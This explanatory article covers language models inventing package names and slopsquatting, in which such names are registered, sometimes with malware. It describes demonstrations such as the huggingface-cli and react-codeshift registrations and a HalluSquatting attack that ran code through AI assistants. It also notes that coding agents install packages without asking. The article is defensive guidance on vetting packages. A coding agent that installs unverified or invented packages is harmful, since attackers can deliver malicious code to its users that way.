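The command `pip install tabula` works, but it installs the wrong package for the PDF request. The table compares tabula with tabula-py using their PyPI pages, *tabula* and *tabula-py*. The figures for tabula come from Ecosyste.ms' *Projects*, and those for tabula-py come from code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*.

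| | tabula | tabula-py |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | formats plain-text tables | extracts tables from PDFs |
| Versions | 5 | 54 |
| Last release | November 2012 | more than a year old in March 2026 |
| Downloads in one month | 32,992 | 382,822 |

The download count for tabula is misleading. The package had nearly 33,000 downloads in a month, but nobody has released a new version since 2012. Some people probably install it by mistake when they want tabula-py, which inflates the count.

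Schipper looked up the 34 different package names that his coding agents had tried to install in August 2026. The only one missing from the registries was a tool he had written and never published. An early version of his script also mistook three ordinary words ("installation", "both" and "binaries") for package names, and all three were registered. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a real tool can fail a lookup and that a name nobody meant to recommend can pass.

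### Slopsquatting

A package may also exist because someone registered a name that models invent, a practice called slopsquatting. Help Net Security's *Package hallucination* credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

In the best-known demonstration, security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions, and they repeatedly recommended `pip install huggingface-cli`, although no such package existed. Willison (2024), in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that Lanyado published a harmless package under that name and saw 30,000 downloads in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure of more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024. Lanyado also uploaded a dummy package to distinguish people from automated scanners, according to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations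 to sneak malicious software packages*.

Many of these downloads may have had nothing to do with a chatbot. A real command-line tool called huggingface-cli comes with another package, huggingface_hub, so people could have guessed the wrong package name themselves. Others may have copied it from a trusted source. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Alibaba's installation instructions for one of its projects included the faulty command.

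The invented name react-codeshift attracted far fewer downloads. Eriksen found it in 237 code repositories in January 2026, but almost all were copies of a single source, and more than 30 belonged to one user. After he registered an empty package under the name, it had about 74 downloads on the first day, mostly from registry mirrors and security scanners, and then one to four a day. He attributes the later downloads to coding agents that followed the copied instructions. This is plausible because downloads of unused packages normally stop after the first day, but the counts don't show who or what downloaded the package.

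Nobody was harmed in either demonstration. *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a third, in which researchers used invented names to run their own code through popular AI assistants. Nobody seems to have been harmed in that one either.

### Malicious packages and their victims

Attackers have published malicious packages with names that a model might invent, but it is hard to show that they chose the names for that reason. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas gives the example of unused-imports, a malicious npm package whose name resembles the legitimate eslint-plugin-unused-imports. The malicious package still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas works for Aikido, which sells protection against such packages, but acknowledges that the attackers' intentions are unproven.

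SC Media's *PhantomRaven malware distributed via npm package registry* describes a campaign that used misspelled and slopsquatted names to collect developers' credentials. CrowdStrike, a security company, says the person behind it has targeted at least nine organisations. That person claims to be a bug-bounty hunter, someone who looks for security flaws for rewards. Endor Labs, another security company, reports that the packages do not appear to have taken any actual passwords or keys.

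*Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports a larger campaign that put almost 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours. Their names were plausible, as hallucinated names are, but that does not prove that any model had recommended them. There seems to be no well-documented case of a named victim who suffered a loss because a model recommended an invented package. The risk is real because the malicious packages exist, but nobody knows how much harm slopsquatting has done.

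### How often invented names get registered

Churilov provides the best measurement of how often invented package names are later registered. Of the 2,282 names that the five models he tested invented in April 2026, 25 (about 1%) had become registered packages by early November. One had contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. He did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register invented names to keep attackers from using them, so a registration is not necessarily an attack.

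A user who looked up these names in the registry about six months later would still have found no package for 99% of them. *Names Can Hurt* reports a much higher share of registered names, about half, but that share includes older, unrelated packages such as tabula, which Churilov does not count as invented.

Churilov's list of 104 names that all five models had invented became public by mistake on 30 April, which let him test whether publishing invented names leads people to register them. Over the next six months, people registered 1 of those 104 names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% of each group. In the main comparison, between names of similar frequency and length, they registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones.

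The 95% interval for that comparison excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points. But this limit depends on just two registrations, and the study could reliably detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few people may have seen the list, since its archived copy had 20 downloads. The result is weak evidence that publishing such names is safe.

The models suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware, which the registries had removed before the test. Some of this malware may have been part of security research. Churilov used the OSV database, and OpenSourceMalware attributes 25–41% of the malicious packages added to OSV between October 2024 and January 2025 to bug-bounty researchers.

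### Checking one package

A user can start by copying the package name from the project's own documentation. This is probably the most useful check, because it connects the name to the people who wrote the software. The documentation for tabula-py, for example, identifies it as a wrapper for tabula-java and links to that program's code. Nobody appears to have measured how many mistakes this check catches. Searching for the documentation is safer than following a link in the model's answer, because models also invent web addresses.

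Documentation can be wrong too. Eriksen's *npx Confusion* describes instructions for MikroORM, a database library, that included a command to run a package that did not exist. Instructions from other projects deserve even less trust, as Alibaba's mistake with huggingface-cli shows.

Next, the user should read the registry's description to confirm the package's purpose. This check rules out tabula for the PDF task, but it offers little protection against an attacker, who can copy the description of a real package.

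The maintainers on the registry page should match the people or organisation behind the project, and the page should link to the project's source code. There is some evidence that such details help identify suspicious packages. *Names Can Hurt* trained a classifier for this purpose, and 82% of its signal came from the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link. But the tests included only 2 to 12 hallucinated names per model, and the classifier flagged tabula, which is apparently harmless. Missing details justify a closer look but don't prove that a package is malicious.

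Some registry pages also show provenance, a signed record of where a release was built. The user should check that this record names the project's own repository. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders publish releases with valid provenance naming their own repositories. GitHub, which owns npm, says it has fixed the flaw, and it is unknown whether anyone exploited it.

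A release from the right repository can still be unsafe. In September 2026, an attacker gained access to a legitimate project and published a malicious version with valid provenance, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports.

A package's release history helps identify recently registered names. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) describes a detector that looks for new packages that list no author. It flagged two packages that a registry lookup had accepted, though with a confidence of only about 0.30. Being new is a poor reason on its own to reject a package, because a library released after the model's training cutoff will also have a short history. If the last release is old, the developers may have abandoned the library, or it may just need few changes.

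A package's long history doesn't make its newest release safe either. Compromised releases of Axios, a JavaScript library with over 70 million weekly downloads, appeared on 31 March 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). It makes sense to wait a few days before installing a new release unless it fixes an urgent security problem. The malicious version in the September attack was the latest one for less than 36 minutes, so waiting even one day would have avoided it.

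Finally, the user should try the package in isolation, for example on a virtual machine with no passwords, keys or private files. A Python virtual environment is not enough, because code in it can still access the user's files. The user should run the package as well as install it, because the malicious code in the September attack ran when the program started, not during installation. A trial can still miss code that runs only on a particular date or computer.

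A coding agent that installs packages without asking leaves no time for these checks. Bloom Security, the company that found the npm flaw, estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's, which is too many for anyone to check carefully by hand. It is more practical to let the agent install only packages that someone has checked and added to an approved list.

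### Checking the whole list

A list can pass all these checks and still omit the best option. No study seems to have tested a complete method for finding omissions, so the following steps rest mostly on reasoning, with some support from related experiments.

1. **Write down the criteria.** These should include the task, the user's constraints and what matters most.
2. **Ask for options released after the training cutoff.** The model needs web search for this, because without it the request invites guesses.
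3. **Ask again without the familiar names.** The user can list the libraries the model has already suggested and ask for others that meet the criteria.
4. **Consult a maintained list and run a dated search.** The list should show when someone last checked it. The search should include the current or previous year and a word such as "benchmark" or "comparison".
5. **Ask the model to compare any option it omitted.** The user should supply the option's documentation and any test results, then check the claims that decide the matter.

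*Names Can Hurt* shows why the second step needs search. Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt twice, and both answers contained a flagged package name for 0–10% of routine prompts and 40–73% of prompts designed to provoke inventions. Some of the latter asked for the "newest and most capable library" for a task. The model is small and had no search, so the rates may not apply to leading models, but asking for the newest library is probably risky with them too.

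In the earlier illustration with seven libraries, the rarest library had a 9% chance of appearing in a list of three. The third step could raise that chance to about 50% if the user rules out the three most popular libraries and the other probabilities keep their proportions. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for different services widened the choice, which gives this step some support. But a model that has run out of real names may start to invent them, so each new name needs the same checks as a single recommended package.

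A second model is an unreliable check on the list because models often share their mistakes, especially if they are related. In *Names Can Hurt*, the larger Llama 3.3 70B was given 85 of the prompts on which Llama 3.1 8B had failed, and it also failed on 71 of them. A model from another company may be a better source of new suggestions, though its agreement doesn't prove that a package exists or that the list is complete.

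The fourth step has the strongest evidence, which comes from OpenRouter's tests of longer searches, although those tests used questions with factual answers. The fifth step can help because a model may have information about a library it did not mention, as with FastAPI in Twist and colleagues' study. Naming an option can bias the answer towards it, so the user can also ask when the familiar library would be the better choice.

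### When to stop searching

Further searching is worthwhile only if the expected benefit outweighs the time it takes. Suppose another hour of searching has a 10% chance of finding a library that would save five hours of work. The expected saving is half an hour, so the search isn't worth it. If the library would save a company 100 hours, the expected saving is ten hours and the search is worth it.

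These probabilities are guesses, but a benchmark can show the most a user could gain by finding a better tool. Docling has an F1 score of 0.90 at locating tables in LaTeX papers, so a user who already has it could gain at most 0.10, while one who had found only pdfplumber could gain much more.

It also makes sense to stop searching when new sources, not just repeated requests to the same model, no longer turn up suitable candidates. A choice that is easy to reverse needs less searching. Someone who needs to extract tables from one PDF can use the first safe library that works, while a company building a product around the library should look further.

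### Checking the PDF list

The user in the PDF example has scientific papers in varied layouts and cares most about accuracy. The model suggested four real packages and INVENTED-NAME.

INVENTED-NAME fails the first check because it has no project documentation. If an attacker had registered it the previous week, a registry lookup would succeed, but the user would still find no established project with that name. tabula-py passes the checks on its name and purpose, though it needs Java 8 or later and Python 3.11 or later. Camelot's documentation confirms the name camelot-py, and the package had a release in June 2026. If pdfplumber and PyMuPDF also pass, the user has four usable packages.

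The user then writes down the criteria and asks for newer libraries and for alternatives to these four. Suppose the model suggests only the unstructured library. Camelot's maintained comparison adds gmft and tablers, but tablers works only on tables with drawn lines, so it does not suit papers with varied layouts. A dated search for benchmarks finds the 2025 study by Soric and colleagues, which adds Docling to the list.

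That study provides strong evidence for Docling. Docling's worst combined score on any document collection was slightly higher than the best that Camelot, PyMuPDF or pdfplumber scored on any collection. The user asks the model to compare Docling with these three and checks its answer against the study. The study has no comparable scores for tabula-py, gmft or unstructured, so any of them could still be better for this user's papers.

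Docling now has to pass the same checks as the other packages. The user finds the package name in Docling's documentation, confirms the maintainers, source and history, and installs it on an isolated machine. The user then runs it on ten public papers that are similar to their own and contain 40 tables in total.

Suppose Docling reproduces 36 of the 40 tables correctly. Another library could get at most four more right, so the user adopts Docling and stops searching. If Docling had reproduced only 20, testing gmft, unstructured and tabula-py on the same papers would have been worth the extra time.
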